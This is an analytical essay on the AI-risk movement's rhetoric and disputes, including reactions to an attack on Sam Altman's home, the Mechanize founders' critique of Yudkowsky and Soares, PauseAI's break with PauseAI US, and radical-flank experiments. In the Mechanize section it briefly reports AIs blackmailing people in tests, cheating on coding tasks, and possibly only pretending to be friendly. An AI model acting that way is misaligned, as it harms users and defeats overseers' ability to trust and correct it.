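Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who writes the newsletter AI Panic, made the strongest complaint. She told Goldman that nobody should be surprised if constant warnings of imminent extinction from Yudkowsky and people like him push somebody into "extreme action". She thought that even speakers who never call for violence could radicalise young, anxious followers, and she asked how long "the people fueling AI panic" expected to avoid responsibility. She pointed to a 2024 documentary in which Elmore urges activists to grasp how little time may be left, though she granted that Elmore was "never advocating violence". She objected to speakers raising the stakes, but she didn't tell Goldman what a responsible speaker who believed in the danger should say instead.

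She also said the warning signs had been there all along, and cited a scare in November 2025. OpenAI had told employees to shelter in place after callers told police that a co-founder of Stop AI had threatened to murder people at the company's offices. No attack followed. Stop AI had just expelled the man, and had itself contacted OpenAI and the police because it feared what he might do. The episode supports Weiss-Blatt's view that activist groups can attract people who frighten even their own colleagues, but it also shows one of those groups acting responsibly.

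Others drew different lessons. Mauro Lubrano, who studies anti-technology extremism at the University of Bath, told Goldman that people too easily confuse groups who want regulation or a pause with those who want to destroy technology by force. He said the Luddites, English textile workers who smashed machines, turned to violence after nobody listened to them, and he thought ignoring such concerns could feed resentment. He also thought it would be wrong to blame violence on the mere existence of campaign groups. Valerie Sizemore, one of Stop AI's leaders, said nonviolent organising mattered more than ever because it gives people "something other than violence to do". *'AI evangelism' is contributing to anti-tech extremism, experts say* (2026), published in July by the GW Program on Extremism, a research centre at George Washington University, reports that experts put some of the blame on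 people who promote AI.

Transformer also said the attack might have been foreseeable, but its reason was that the movement had sounded the alarm before building a coalition that could turn anger into politics. People who knew the AI debate well quickly condemned the attack, while many of the jokes and offers of bail money came from Reddit and Instagram users outside that debate. Many people seem to dislike AI executives without having been influenced by Yudkowsky. These are only a handful of comments, but they count against the theory that arguments about extinction are what make people approve of violence.

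### Whether to soften a sincere warning

The named groups all reject violence, but a warning can contribute to an attack that the speaker would hate. According to court filings that Newsday describes, Moreno-Gama wrote of "impending extinction", so the movement's ideas had probably reached him. Nobody has shown that milder warnings would have affected him differently, especially if he was psychotic, as his lawyer says.

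Transformer describes how someone who believes that everyone will die if anybody builds superintelligence might come to see burning down an executive's house as the lesser evil, much as some people would divert a runaway trolley towards one person to save five. But unlike pulling the lever, an attack on Altman would not prevent the deaths, because Anthropic, Google and the Chinese companies would carry on. Studies of other movements also mostly find that violence reduces support for a cause. Yudkowsky and Soares want a worldwide ban, which only governments can enforce.

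To justify an attack even on his own terms, a frightened person must therefore also believe that violence would help. A speaker can say that AI may kill everyone while also saying bluntly that violence would not help, and that it would be wrong even if it did.

Some defenders of blunt speech might prefer to weigh its harms against its benefits. Suppose that frank warnings cause one killing but lower the chance of extinction by one in a million. With about 8 billion people alive, that saves 8,000 lives on average, far more than the one lost. This reasoning should worry the defenders, because an attacker could use it too, with his own guess about how much his attack would help. It is safer to defend frankness by arguing that the public can't make decisions about a danger that experts misdescribe, and to rule out violence regardless of any such calculation.

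Transformer cites the climate movement as reassurance. Activists have called climate change an existential threat for decades, yet oil executives have not faced the violence one would expect if such messages reliably radicalised people. The American fight over abortion is less reassuring. Some opponents of abortion believe that doctors who perform it are killing children, and a few have murdered those doctors. In 2009 one of them shot George Tiller, a Kansas doctor whom the television host Bill O'Reilly had repeatedly called "Tiller the baby killer". Warnings about AI are closer to this case in one respect, because a few well-known people run the leading companies.

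Opponents of abortion had no need to pretend to believe something milder, but they should have avoided telling audiences over and over that a particular man was a killer, which put him in danger and added nothing to the argument. After April, Soares's decision to discourage debate about whether AI company employees are evil looks like good judgement. It is reasonable to ask speakers not to vilify people, because they can comply without being dishonest, but someone who believes the risk is 90 percent would have to lie to say it is 10 percent.

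If merely saying that AI could cause human extinction radicalises people, then campaigners should stop saying it, but so should Altman and the other company heads who signed the 2023 statement on extinction.

### One man as the whole movement

Weiss-Blatt used Yudkowsky as her example of a prominent "doomer". The previous November, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) had gone further in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*. They founded Mechanize, a company whose long-term goal is to automate all valuable work in the economy, and they wanted to answer critics who say their work will destroy the world. They complained that the AI safety community has no standard argument to reply to, but wrote that it does have "a central figure", so they replied to the book by Yudkowsky and Soares.

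Barnett and colleagues mainly object that nobody could test the book's theory. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that AIs trained by anything like current methods will end up with alien goals, and they cite cases in which AIs blackmailed people in tests, cheated on coding tasks or praised Hitler. Barnett and colleagues answer that this behaviour is distinctly human. They also object that if a friendly AI may only be pretending, no behaviour could count against the theory. By that reasoning, they argue, a colleague who brings homemade cookies to the office might be planning to poison everyone.

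They also reject the book's comparison between training an AI and evolution. Evolution can shape a brain only indirectly, through genes, while training directly adjusts every connection in a network. They expect AI to pass through many stages between harmless and unstoppable, which would give engineers time to find and fix problems, as they did with cars and planes.

The cookie comparison is funny but not quite fair. Yudkowsky and Soares had given a reason to distrust a chatbot's friendliness, which is that a company had trained it repeatedly until it sounded friendly, and nobody has done that to the colleague. The point about gradual progress is better. Clara Collier, who worries about superintelligence herself, had made a similar one in Asterisk two months earlier.

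If public disagreement helps opponents, Barnett and colleagues had an excellent opportunity to use it. They could have written that even people who fear superintelligence think the book fails to prove its case, but they quoted only Yudkowsky and Soares and made the objection themselves. Barnett and his two colleagues had all worked at Epoch AI, a research group that shares a major funder with much of the AI risk movement, so they had little need of book reviews to find the argument's weaknesses.

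The Mechanize founders' choice of target is partly defensible, since they said openly that they were picking the nearest thing to a standard text, and they quoted it at length. But they also face critics such as Christiano and Karnofsky, who put the risk far below certainty and expect AI to improve more gradually. Refuting the book does little to answer them. A reader wondering whether Mechanize's work is dangerous would learn only why its founders disagree with their most pessimistic critics.

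Readers argued when somebody shared the essay on the Effective Altruism Forum. One found it hard to trust people whose business is to accelerate AI. Another replied that MIRI pays Yudkowsky $600,000 a year and Soares $235,000, and that the money would stop if they decided the danger was low. A third, a former MIRI intern, said these salaries were modest for the AI industry, and that Barnett would probably be a billionaire if Mechanize succeeded. This exchange on the movement's own forum contains a more quotable attack on Yudkowsky's motives than anything in the essay. People who worry about infighting have this kind of material in mind, though the salaries would have been just as quotable if an opponent had looked them up.

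### The September 2026 backlash

The largest attack on the movement that looked organised came in September 2026, after Jacob Coxon announced his resignation from Anthropic. His Twitter thread, posted on the 8th, had 173 million views by the end of the month. Weeks of serious press coverage of AI risk followed, and so did a wave of posts attacking people who warn about it.

For *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, Johnston (2026) used keyword searches and AI tools to collect more than 10,000 tweets from the period and sort them into nine lines of attack. They included calling effective altruism a "doomer cult", connecting AI safety to the "woke left", criticising METR, and arguing that existing liability laws make regulation unnecessary. Each had been around for a long time and spiked just after Coxon resigned. The White House reposted a Pentagon account's call for "Americanism, not effective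 altruism". Around the same time, Donald Trump called fears of AI taking over the world "a HOAX".

Johnston found that much of this came from accounts tied to the White House, the AI industry or political groups working for it. Among them were the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and Leading the Future, a political network that opposes state regulation of AI. He concluded that industry insiders and their allies were running the kind of messaging campaign they accused the safety groups of running.

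Johnston is a participant in this argument. He founded the Midas Project, a watchdog group that campaigns to hold AI companies to their safety promises, and he plainly welcomes the public's growing concern. But he includes points that don't help his case. He says many well-funded groups are trying to get warnings about AI in front of the public and deserve scepticism too. He also names loud critics with no known industry ties, including a few on the left who think fear of AI is industry hype.

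He has good evidence that industry figures took part, but weaker evidence that anyone coordinated them. He selected the accounts because they were promoting these attacks, so his figures can't show what share of all criticism came from industry. One would also expect a sudden spike after a thread with 173 million views, even if the critics had no plan. Payments, shared drafts or the same unusual phrases appearing within minutes of one another would be better evidence of coordination.

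Money linked to AI companies has gone to both sides, which complicates each side's story about the other. Gage (2026) reports in *The AI factions* that Leading the Future took $25 million each from Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, and another $25 million from OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and Anna Brockman. That makes it strange to accuse the safety side of trying to entrench OpenAI. But Anthropic gave $40 million to a nonprofit that supports binding rules. In the 2026 midterm elections, political committees that favour regulation, including populist ones with little interest in extinction, spent $44.4 million, while the industry side spent $27.9 million.

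Johnston thought the backlash was in many ways working. Its backers did poorly in November, when Leading the Future lost all three competitive general-election races it entered. But Democrats gained more than 40 House seats in that election, and most of the Republicans whom the Anthropic-funded network supported also lost. The results are therefore very weak evidence about whether the tweets damaged the movement's reputation.

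### Whether opponents gain more from speakers or from quarrels

If the friction objection is right about how much opponents value allies' criticism, they should often quote one part of the movement against another. The main examples from late 2025 and 2026 look different:

| Critic | What the critic used |
|---|---|
| Barnett and colleagues, November 2025 | A book by Yudkowsky and Soares, treated as the movement's main case |
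| Weiss-Blatt, April 2026 | Warnings of extinction by Yudkowsky and Elmore |
| The accounts Johnston studied, September 2026 | Links to effective altruism, the left and METR |
| Crozier, October 2026 | The wider politics of an activist network |

The last of these, the Washington Examiner article *Activist network wants you scared of AI* (Crozier, 2026), presents AI as one more talking point for groups that want Americans to fear their own economy and military. This sort of attack works by association. It doesn't depend on a careless interview or a public quarrel, so the movement can't prevent it by choosing better speakers or keeping its disagreements private.

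In these four examples, opponents made more use of prominent speakers than of allies' rebukes, which favours those who want message discipline. But four examples are too few to settle the matter, and opponents might make more use of a larger quarrel, such as PauseAI's later disavowal of its American branch. The objection to policing spokespeople is also partly that quarrels use up time and goodwill, which can't be measured from a list of opponents' articles.

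The two kinds of exploitation can also reinforce each other, as the case of John Sherman shows. Sherman made a damaging remark about burning down AI labs, and the Center for AI Safety parted ways with him, which gave it an answer to anyone who asked whether it approved. But anyone who recounts the break has to repeat the remark, as Transformer did after the attack on Altman's home. That repetition is worth accepting when the remark is about arson. Publicly dismissing a speaker over a hat would be harder to justify, because the dismissal would be the only reason for anyone to write about the hat.

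In April, Elmore could point to an older break with the founders of Stop AI, who had once been involved in PauseAI. She told Goldman that she "kicked them out" because they wanted to break the law in their protests. This helped her because the rule was clear and she had enforced it long before a reporter called. Weiss-Blatt still criticised the two groups together.

More discipline would not satisfy the opponents, because they make opposite complaints. Barnett and colleagues objected that the movement has no agreed argument, while the September critics described it as a carefully managed "psyop". If every speaker had kept to the same script, the "psyop" charge would have been easier to believe. LessWrong users' arguments about Yudkowsky's fedora make it hard to believe that anyone is managing them.

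## PauseAI's break with PauseAI US in 2026

Around the beginning of September 2026, Maxime Fournes, the chief executive of PauseAI, emailed its supporters to say that it no longer endorsed the leadership of PauseAI US. He chiefly meant Holly Elmore, who founded and runs the American group, and he objected to attacks on people's character. Elmore had insulted people but, unlike John Sherman, had not talked about arson. LessWrong users disagreed about whether the insults were enough reason to withdraw the endorsement.

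### Two organisations with one name

Joep Meindertsma started PauseAI in the Netherlands in 2023, and Elmore set up PauseAI US soon afterwards. In 2025 PauseAI described itself as a network of national organisations "each running their own campaigns", gave PauseAI US as its example, and listed Elmore in its leadership team. By early 2026 Fournes had taken over as chief executive, and PauseAI had moved Elmore's name to a list of national chapters that also included Spain, Germany, Sweden and France. A reader of the website would have taken PauseAI US for a branch of PauseAI.

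The leaders of both groups stressed their independence when the other group was a liability. Elmore did so when she spoke to Goldman after the April attack on Sam Altman's home. That summer PauseAI published *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement*, with a note that the post did not cover PauseAI US, "a distinct entity with a different leadership team and approach". One commenter replied that the public doesn't make that distinction, and that a good deed by either group reflects well on the other. On the Effective Altruism Forum, a reader thought PauseAI should say much more about its American branch while asking for money.

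Two readers' experiences support the commenter. After the announcement, one LessWrong user realised they had disliked PauseAI for about a year because of things the American group had done. Another had hesitated to join PauseAI's British group because they assumed PauseAI approved of Elmore's approach. These are only two people, but they were describing their own reactions, whereas most complaints about a spokesperson are guesses about how other people will react.

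Elmore's group had itself been blamed for another group's actions. In the comments on her *Thoughts on my relationship to EA*, from around the end of 2025, a reader accused PauseAI of interrupting a talk by the head of the Centre for Effective Altruism and calling him a murderer, then found out that Stop AI had done it. Elmore answered that Stop AI's founders had "really" wronged her group by more or less stealing its name after she threw them out.

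### What Elmore said about people

Elmore was an effective altruist for a decade. She has a doctorate in evolutionary biology from Harvard, where she also organised for the movement. She worked at Rethink Priorities until, by her account, campaigning for a pause forced her to quit. Many of the people she now criticises come from what she calls "kind of my extended family". She puts the chance of doom at 50 to 60 percent.

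Elmore traces her "call-out phase" to November 2025, when Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who had worked at Open Philanthropy, announced that he was joining Anthropic. In a long post about the decision, he said that companies like Anthropic were building something with a significant probability of destroying humanity's future. Elmore responded "Sellout" on Twitter and called the post "grade A cope". *The moral critic of the AI industry*, an introduction to an interview with her, says that its writer had been inclined to sympathise with Carlsmith until her remark made the writer wonder whether that was too forgiving. The writer found her bluntness clarifying, whether or not one agrees with it.

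She criticized a longer list of people in mid-2026 on Liron Shapira's show, in *Let's CALL OUT the AI Doom “Enablers” Joining OpenAI & Anthropic*. She described Amanda Askell, the philosopher who leads Anthropic's work on the character of its AI model Claude, as "One of the most egocentric and hubristic people ever". She said that what the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz does is the definition of regulatory capture. She also stood by her April tweet about Dean Ball, a policy analyst who had worked on the US government's AI policy: "I hope this traitor never plans to work in government again."

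Each of these insults has an argument behind it that is usually better than the insult. Elmore thinks nobody at a private company should be writing the values of a system that may end up more powerful than people. In her view, Carlsmith set out the reasons against taking the job and then took it, and readers congratulated him for his honesty. She compares Mowshowitz to a bank regulator who has an office in the bank and thinks of the bankers as colleagues. He warns that AI will probably kill everyone but also writes fondly about using Claude, which she says teaches readers that they can believe in the danger without changing anything.

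The case against Ball is weaker. In the clip Elmore relied on, Ball asked whether he would rather see AI companies usurp some of the government's power or the government take over the world, and he sided with the West Coast companies. Elmore took this as endorsing a coup. Shapira suggested that Ball might only have meant that private companies do some things better than governments. When Ball joined OpenAI, Elmore had also taunted him by saying he had wanted a job at Anthropic instead. Shapira pointed out that she didn't know this, and Elmore answered that she was willing to speculate more than the rules of debate allow.

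Shapira, a member and supporter of PauseAI US, thinks it is valuable when she tells people that their job is wrong, but he called it "a dick move" when she tells the public what is going on inside their heads. He was sure that at least one or two out of ten such guesses would be right. That is a weak defence, because if only two were right, she would have publicly misdescribed eight people.

He then asked why she had never called him out. He praises Claude's coding tool on his show and owns shares in companies such as Google because he expects AI to make them richer before it goes wrong. Elmore said investing in AI was morally corrupting. When he suggested that their friendship was protecting him, she agreed that it might be. She had sent Mowshowitz three angry tweets, though by her account he admits to nothing worse. She conceded that she had misjudged how hard he would take them and that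 she often says things more angrily than she needs to.

### Why she does it

Elmore mainly argues that polite criticism has no effect on the people she is trying to reach. If she humbly asks somebody at Anthropic whether they have considered that the work might be wrong, she says, they will answer that they have thought about AI safety for ten years and explain why the company has to build AI, and the exchange will let them feel thoughtful. She would rather say "Bullshit", which she describes as "hitting people in a sensitive place and making them look inside". She thinks good people will care more about whether she is right than about whether she was rude.

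Elmore also refuses to give people the benefit of the doubt about their motives. "The benefit of the doubt is what the AI industry depends on," she told Shapira, because it lets everyone wait until the harm is beyond question, when it may be too late. She introduced a June newsletter post called "On callouts" by saying that to hesitate would be to "sell out the entire world for their comfort".

Elmore is right that social approval is part of what keeps people in these jobs. In June 2025 she complained in *Holly_Elmore's Quick takes* of a "serious courage problem" among effective altruists, saying that she saw fear in people's eyes at the thought of opposing the AI companies. A reader of *Holly Elmore's Shortform* who had worked at OpenAI agreed, saying that the companies had made it cool to race ahead and uncool to say that racing might kill everyone, and that such pressure affects even people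 who think they are immune. Social disapproval might therefore help to persuade people to leave.

There is little sign yet that callouts deter people from working at AI companies. Ball joined OpenAI within three months of being called a "traitor" in her tweet, and Carlsmith still worked at Anthropic. Some people may have quietly left or turned down an offer, since people don't usually announce that an insult changed their mind. The writer who felt too forgiving of Carlsmith is better evidence that callouts have an effect, and suggests that they may affect bystanders more than the people they name.

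According to a LessWrong commenter's summary, Elmore also argues that callouts bring in donations and recruits. The commenter didn't find this decisive, and thought that harsh moral condemnation had not worked very well for animal advocates, whose movement Elmore knows well. In the comments on *Thoughts on my relationship to EA*, one critic asked her to check whether her donors had come from her angry posts or from her earlier ones arguing for a pause. Another commenter replied that her antagonism was "a breath of fresh air" to people who were tired of effective altruism and wanted to find like-minded people.

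When Elmore wrote a farewell post telling effective altruists that they should all be ashamed, one donor replied that they had given PauseAI $30,000, partly because of two of her earlier posts. One argued for taking AI safety to the public, the other argued that a pause was the only safe approach to AI systems that might be conscious, and neither was a callout. The donor thought it was a bad idea for her to write off people like them.

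She was writing off a lot of potential allies. Another commenter cited a survey of the forum's users in which 60 percent supported a ban or some kind of pause: 13 percent wanted nobody ever to build AGI, 26 percent wanted some sort of pause now, and 21 percent wanted one if a particular event or threshold came. Only 5 percent wanted to speed up. A defender answered that her target was wider than the 5 percent and included people who fear AI but stay friends with those who build it. This is a fair reading of her, but it is hard to run a popular campaign against such a broad group.

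Elmore had also been policed herself. She says that the forum's moderators reprimanded her for being upset with its users in the same week that they featured one of her posts, and that she mostly stopped writing there because she felt she could not make her case if it made people feel bad. If her account is right, the moderators made the forum politer but also discouraged her from posting most of what she would have said there about pausing AI.

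### The rule on actions and character

Fournes wrote in his email that PauseAI's members may point out harmful actions, but that PauseAI condemns "attacks on people's character". He argued that such attacks conflict with PauseAI's commitment to nonviolence and vilify people it hopes to win over, and that a movement that runs on shaming and personal drama will not be broad or last long.

Some of this was already PauseAI's policy. PauseAI's *Code of Conduct* prohibits name-calling and singling people out for ridicule, although that rule appears alongside rules on drink and harassment and seems to be mostly about behaviour in PauseAI's own spaces. The new rule also protects opponents. PauseAI's *Respectful dialogue will create the conditions for an AI pause* gives the practical reason that many people in the industry think they are trapped in a race they can't stop. Fournes and some of his staff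 and volunteers used to be engineers in that industry, so they have grounds for thinking such people can change sides.

The rule sounds simple, but it is difficult to apply even to Elmore's own remarks.

| Statement | What it is about | Allowed? |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic has revised its safety commitments | An action | Yes |
| It is wrong to work at an AI company | An action | Yes |
| "Sellout" (Elmore on Carlsmith) | An action and the motive for it | Unclear |
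| Ball really wanted to work at Anthropic | A motive | Probably not |
| "One of the most egocentric and hubristic people ever" (Elmore on Askell) | Character | No |
| This executive broke three promises, so don't trust the fourth | Character, judged from actions | Not if the rule is taken literally |

The AI safety researcher Richard Ngo objected because of cases like the one in the bottom row. He said that people can't cooperate ethically unless they can judge and criticise one another's characters. A company's promise to stop training a dangerous model matters only if its leaders would keep it, and nobody can estimate that without forming a view of them. Ngo also called it absurd to treat criticism of someone's character as a kind of violence. He thought this mistake was serious enough to cast doubt on the rest of PauseAI's reasoning, and said it was one of the errors that had allowed the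 AI safety movement to become ideologically captured.

He is right that calling Askell hubristic is not violent. PauseAI has a better argument if it means only that blaming individuals can make violence more likely. Elmore has made that argument herself. She told Shapira that she received some frightening comments after Nirit Weiss-Blatt linked PauseAI's rhetoric to the April attack, and that someone who accuses her of directing violence could inspire violence against her. She would presumably say that Weiss-Blatt's accusation was false, but true accusations can also inspire violence.

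Elmore's critics and defenders also disagreed about whether doing something bad makes someone a bad person. One LessWrong user set out the reasoning that somebody who helps build more powerful AI, although it may well kill everyone, is doing something bad and is therefore a bad person. The user thought the last step failed unless the person knew that what they were doing was bad. Elmore would say that they do know, since the companies openly talk about the risk of catastrophe. But someone can know that AI is dangerous without knowing that their own job makes it more so. The Anthropic employee who told Soares's readers that there was a 25 percent chance his work was a horrible mistake plainly knew that AI was dangerous but doubted that his work made it more so, and it would be odd to call him wicked for being wrong.

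Geoffrey Miller's 2025 comment *A plea for having the courage to morally stigmatize the people* argued for what PauseAI now forbids. It says that humans morally judge people as well as their actions, and that campaigners who won't condemn anyone look as if they don't believe their own warnings. This is a problem for any group that says a few thousand engineers may kill everybody and then speaks of them with respect. A reader who was undecided about PauseAI's rule suggested that campaigners could show they were serious, and put off fewer people than insults do, by organising boycotts and taking AI companies to court at every opportunity.

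The best proposal in the discussion was to give organisations and individuals different rules. PauseAI could state as an organisation that OpenAI's board had the power to fire Altman and used it, and that he was soon chief executive again, because anybody can check these facts. Members will differ on whether to trust him, so they should give their judgements under their own names. This would keep what Ngo wants and spare volunteers from answering for somebody else's opinion of Dean Ball. It would have been hard to apply to Elmore, though, because according to another commenter she says that her personal attacks do represent her organisation's views.

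Shapira defended her on different grounds. He wrote on LessWrong that she often makes careful moral judgements he agrees with, along with some she hasn't argued for well enough, and that watching her go further than anyone else gives him room to go further too. His account of her effect on him is believable, but it doesn't show whether harsh speakers help moderate ones in general. Researchers have tested that question in other movements.

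### The case for cutting ties

Yudkowsky took PauseAI's side. He denied that the split was petty infighting and said that, as far as he knew, PauseAI had legitimate reasons for needing to sever ties. When Ngo pressed him, he explained that he meant that in PauseAI's position he would be frantic to get away from PauseAI US and would probably change his organisation's name to do it. He said he was not endorsing each paragraph of the announcement.

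Yudkowsky was not a neutral judge. A couple of months earlier, Elmore had told Shapira that a long conversation had more or less ended her relationship with Yudkowsky. As she recalled it, he disliked her calling out AI company employees, repeatedly compared it to executing prisoners of war, and said, "I'm afraid what you will do if you have power in my movement." She replied that these people weren't her prisoners and that she was shaming them from a distance for something they were actually doing. She suspected that he was partly defending his turf. This is her version of a private conversation, but it fits with what he wrote in September.

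Several people complained about how Elmore had treated them. David Kasten, who works in AI safety, described "an ongoing pattern of harassing, psychologizing, and oddly Bible-quoting actions" towards him, and said that she had compared him to a defender of slavery. The quarrel started when he posted a tweet that seemed friendly to AI companies. He says it was a joke, but a commenter who looked it up said that it didn't read like one and didn't blame Elmore for taking it at face value. Kasten replied that this ignored the slavery comparison. Another person accused Elmore of implying that a well-known pseudonymous writer on AI was deliberately promoting violence.

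These complaints come from people with a grievance, and PauseAI's announcement did little to help readers check them. One commenter noticed that it quoted hardly any of Elmore's words and supplied some, including her view that "There is no 'right' way to deliver this vital critique" because the people who need to hear it are doing wrong. Another guessed that PauseAI had stated an abstract principle because a detailed list of what she had said would have looked petty and personal. Anyone who disowns a spokesperson faces that difficulty, but the principle PauseAI chose was too broad, and readers spent much of their time attacking it instead of discussing what she had done.

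Elmore's critics were not always careful either. One accused her of something on LessWrong, then admitted in capital letters that someone else had done it. Another recalled that she had refused ever to work with Shapira again, then had to add that the two had made up. Elmore makes the same sort of mistake. When the critic commenting on *Thoughts on my relationship to EA* asked about her donors, she accused him of threatening not to care about AI risk because she had made him uncomfortable. A reader who knew him replied that he had worked with one of her staff on a project on grassroots lobbying of Congress, and that she was sometimes "shooting at the wrong targets". People are bad at judging strangers from a few posts, which would be a good reason for a rule like PauseAI's, and a better one than nonviolence.

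### "Nuremberg trials"

The other reason for restraint is that opponents need a way out. This came up mostly in an argument over whether AI developers should one day stand trial. In *Holly's basilisk*, in June 2026, Elmore imagined that a disaster had persuaded the world to pause AI, and told the people who build it, "you're going to be tried and you're probably going to jail." She compared this to the Nuremberg trials, where Nazi leaders were charged with crimes against humanity, a legal category that did not exist when they acted. Critics said the comparison suggested inventing crimes after the fact and executing the losers. Habryka replied that he absolutely supported trials under existing laws, such as those on reckless endangerment, and that civilised countries hold trials instead of resorting to violence. Elmore had already told Shapira that she wasn't advocating executions or vigilante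 justice, that jail would be just, and that she might give it up in exchange for cooperation.

One of Habryka's critics cited Sun Tzu and the economist Thomas Schelling for the principle that you shouldn't leave an enemy with nothing to lose. Suppose an engineer at an AI company thinks there is a 30 percent chance of a pause, and a 50 percent chance that a pause would lead to trials. Staying at the company then carries a 15 percent risk of trial. If leaving now would remove that risk, the threat of trial is a reason to leave. If the engineer would still be tried for past work, the risk is 15 percent either way, and the threat becomes a reason to fight the campaign, because the only way to reduce the risk is to make a pause less likely.

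Elmore seems to want to offer people a way out, since she told Shapira that she wrote the essay to show them they could still leave. One reader of the essay explicitly offered to forgive company leaders for almost everything if they stopped soon. But it is hard to promise people forgiveness while calling them traitors and sellouts, and an engineer who has read Elmore's tweets may not believe the promise. PauseAI said in its email that it wanted to make it easy for people with different views to come round.

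### Money

PauseAI may have had another reason for cutting ties. Habryka blamed some of its behaviour on the Survival and Flourishing Fund, a large funder of work on AI risk that mostly gives away money from Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. He said the fund had blocked all grants to advocacy, and had also blocked anything resembling a call for violence, under a definition so broad that it covered "jokes in which a fictional character advocates for violence". He said PauseAI had more or less been told that this was why it couldn't get money, and that some funders and their political allies were very angry, largely because of PauseAI US. His best explanation for the strange rule about character was that PauseAI had become paranoid about upsetting them.

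Habryka is describing other people's decisions, and part of his account doesn't fit his explanation very well. If the fund refused to support any advocacy, disowning Elmore would not have helped PauseAI get its money, because PauseAI would still have been an advocacy group. Cutting ties makes financial sense only if PauseAI expected the ban to end or was thinking of other donors. The fund can't always have had this ban, since Elmore named it among her supporters around the end of 2025.

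PauseAI needed money. In replies to readers of *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement*, Fournes said that one significant donation would keep it going for another two months, and that if the money ran out it would go back to relying on volunteers. He pointed out that the Future of Life Institute had spent $17 million in 2024 and that ControlAI's budget was about ten times PauseAI's. He thought it very important to keep a good reputation. He also said that people like Yoshua Bengio deliberately keep some distance from PauseAI's advocacy to protect their position in the middle.

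A funder that dislikes a speaker can decline to fund her, and she can look for money elsewhere. The pressure Habryka describes would go further, because if a funder also avoids groups that share her organisation's name, those groups have a reason to denounce her without being asked. They may not know how far they would have adopted their new principle without that pressure. One LessWrong user thought a funder should be open about the pressure and offer Elmore a deal. She would give the name "PauseAI US" to the international group and be about 10 percent more cautious in criticising people, and in return she would get help to start a more combative organisation under a different name. This would still be policing, but Elmore would know the terms and could refuse them.

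Elmore says that in 2023 Open Philanthropy gave her nonsensical reasons for not looking into a pause, and she now believes that its staff lied to her because they serve Anthropic's interests. The two organizations do have ties, since Open Philanthropy's co-founder, Holden Karnofsky, is married to Anthropic's president and now works at Anthropic too. But a funder can turn down a new campaign because it doubts the campaign will work, and the only evidence she offers of a lie is how poor the reasons seemed to her.

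She responded by seeking money from many donors. She projected a budget of $440,000 for a staff of three, and hoped to raise $1 million for 2026. She thought having many donors gave her more control over her mission than charities have when they rely entirely on one or two big funders. It presumably also made her harder to restrain, because no single donor could threaten to shut her down. One commenter still expected the announcement to finally drive some donors away, and thought PauseAI US might close for lack of funds.

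She kept speaking publicly after the announcement, and on 5 September her newsletter carried an interview with Gary Marcus about why OpenAI in particular should have to pause. Three days later Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, and Fournes soon told everyone who worked in AI safety to drop what they were doing and call journalists and legislators, preferably through an existing organisation. "We are capacity constrained and need your help," he wrote. PauseAI had just told its American supporters that it looked forward to building more with them, but it had disowned PauseAI US, the group in their country that shared its name.

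## Experiments on radical and moderate voices in other movements

Researchers who study protest have measured how a radical group's campaigning affects a more moderate group with the same cause, mostly in the animal rights and climate movements. Neither PauseAI nor Elmore's defenders had measured the closely related effect of a harsh speaker on milder allies.

The sociologist Herbert Haines coined the term "radical flank effect" for the effect a movement's radicals have on its moderates. According to the protest magazine Waging Nonviolence (2022), he studied donations to the seven major American civil rights organisations from 1952 to 1970. He concluded that white donors gave more to the moderate organisations as black radicalism grew, though many people would have expected a backlash. But which change caused the other can't be inferred from donations alone. Radicals may turn to more extreme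 tactics because moderates are already getting all the attention, which would make it look as if the radicals caused the moderates' success.

### Radical tactics and radical aims

*Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions* (Simpson, Willer and Feinberg, 2022) avoided this problem by using invented groups. In the first experiment, 1,116 people from an American online panel read about an animal rights group. Some read that it held marches and teach-ins, and others that it blocked traffic, doused streets and meat trucks with blood and entrails, and sometimes advocated violence. The researchers separately varied the group's goal, which was either kinder farms and less meat or a complete end to eating animals. Everyone then read the same description of a second, peaceful group and rated their support for it on a seven-point scale.

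| Change in the first group | Support for that group | Support for the peaceful group |
|---|---|---|
| Radical tactics instead of moderate ones | −0.95 | +0.24 |
| Radical aims instead of moderate ones | −1.93 | about 0 |

The second experiment had 1,656 participants and two invented climate groups. When activists from one group damaged fossil fuel companies' property and threw stones and bottles at employees' cars, support for the other, peaceful group rose from 69.3 to 73.2 out of 100. Willingness to sign the peaceful group's petition or go to one of its events rose from 48.9 to 53.1. The first group's demand for an end to all fossil fuels within a year, instead of a 15-year phase-out for cars and heating, had no detectable effect on the peaceful group. Republicans and Democrats reacted similarly.

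These effects are small. The standard deviation of support in the second experiment was about 28 points, so a four-point shift is about a seventh of a standard deviation.

Simpson and colleagues explain the peaceful group's gain as a contrast effect. Participants who had just read about stone-throwers rated the peaceful group's tactics as less radical, at 15 out of 100 instead of 19, and identified with the group more. A tactic can therefore hurt the group that uses it and still help the movement's moderates, because people think less of the stone-throwers and also judge everyone else by comparison with them. The researchers measured these reactions but did not vary them separately, so they are less sure of the explanation than of the gain itself.

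Participants in the experiments read about a peaceful group alongside either a radical group or another moderate one, and nobody read about the peaceful group alone. The results therefore show what might happen if a radical group became moderate, but not what would happen if it disappeared. This makes them better evidence about asking an AI risk spokesperson to soften than about asking one to step aside.

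Radical groups also tend to have both radical tactics and radical aims, but moderates seem to have gained most from groups that combined violent tactics with modest demands. In the animal rights experiment, radical tactics raised support for the peaceful group by 0.42 when the group using them had moderate aims, but by only 0.05 when it had radical ones. That difference may be due to chance. The climate experiment leaned the same way, with gains of 5.1 points for moderate aims and 2.6 for radical ones.

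### A week on the M25

In November 2022, activists from Just Stop Oil spent a week disrupting the M25, the motorway around London, by climbing the gantries over it. Social Change Lab, which knew the dates in advance, had the polling company YouGov survey 1,741 people just before the protests and 1,415 of them again afterwards. Support for Friends of the Earth, a much more moderate environmental group, rose from 50.3 to 52.9 percent, which the lab said was equivalent to 1.75 million people. Markus Ostarek, who analysed the data, and his colleagues published a version of the study in Nature Sustainability in 2024.

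Just Stop Oil's protests do not account for all of the 1.75 million. A United Nations climate summit opened the day before the protests began, and the survey had no comparison group of people who had missed them. The better evidence is that people whose awareness of Just Stop Oil rose more also tended to increase their support for Friends of the Earth more. Each extra point of awareness was associated with 0.09 points more support. Average awareness rose by 0.21 points, so if the link is causal, it accounts for about 0.02 points of added support, roughly a third of the 0.06 that the lab found.

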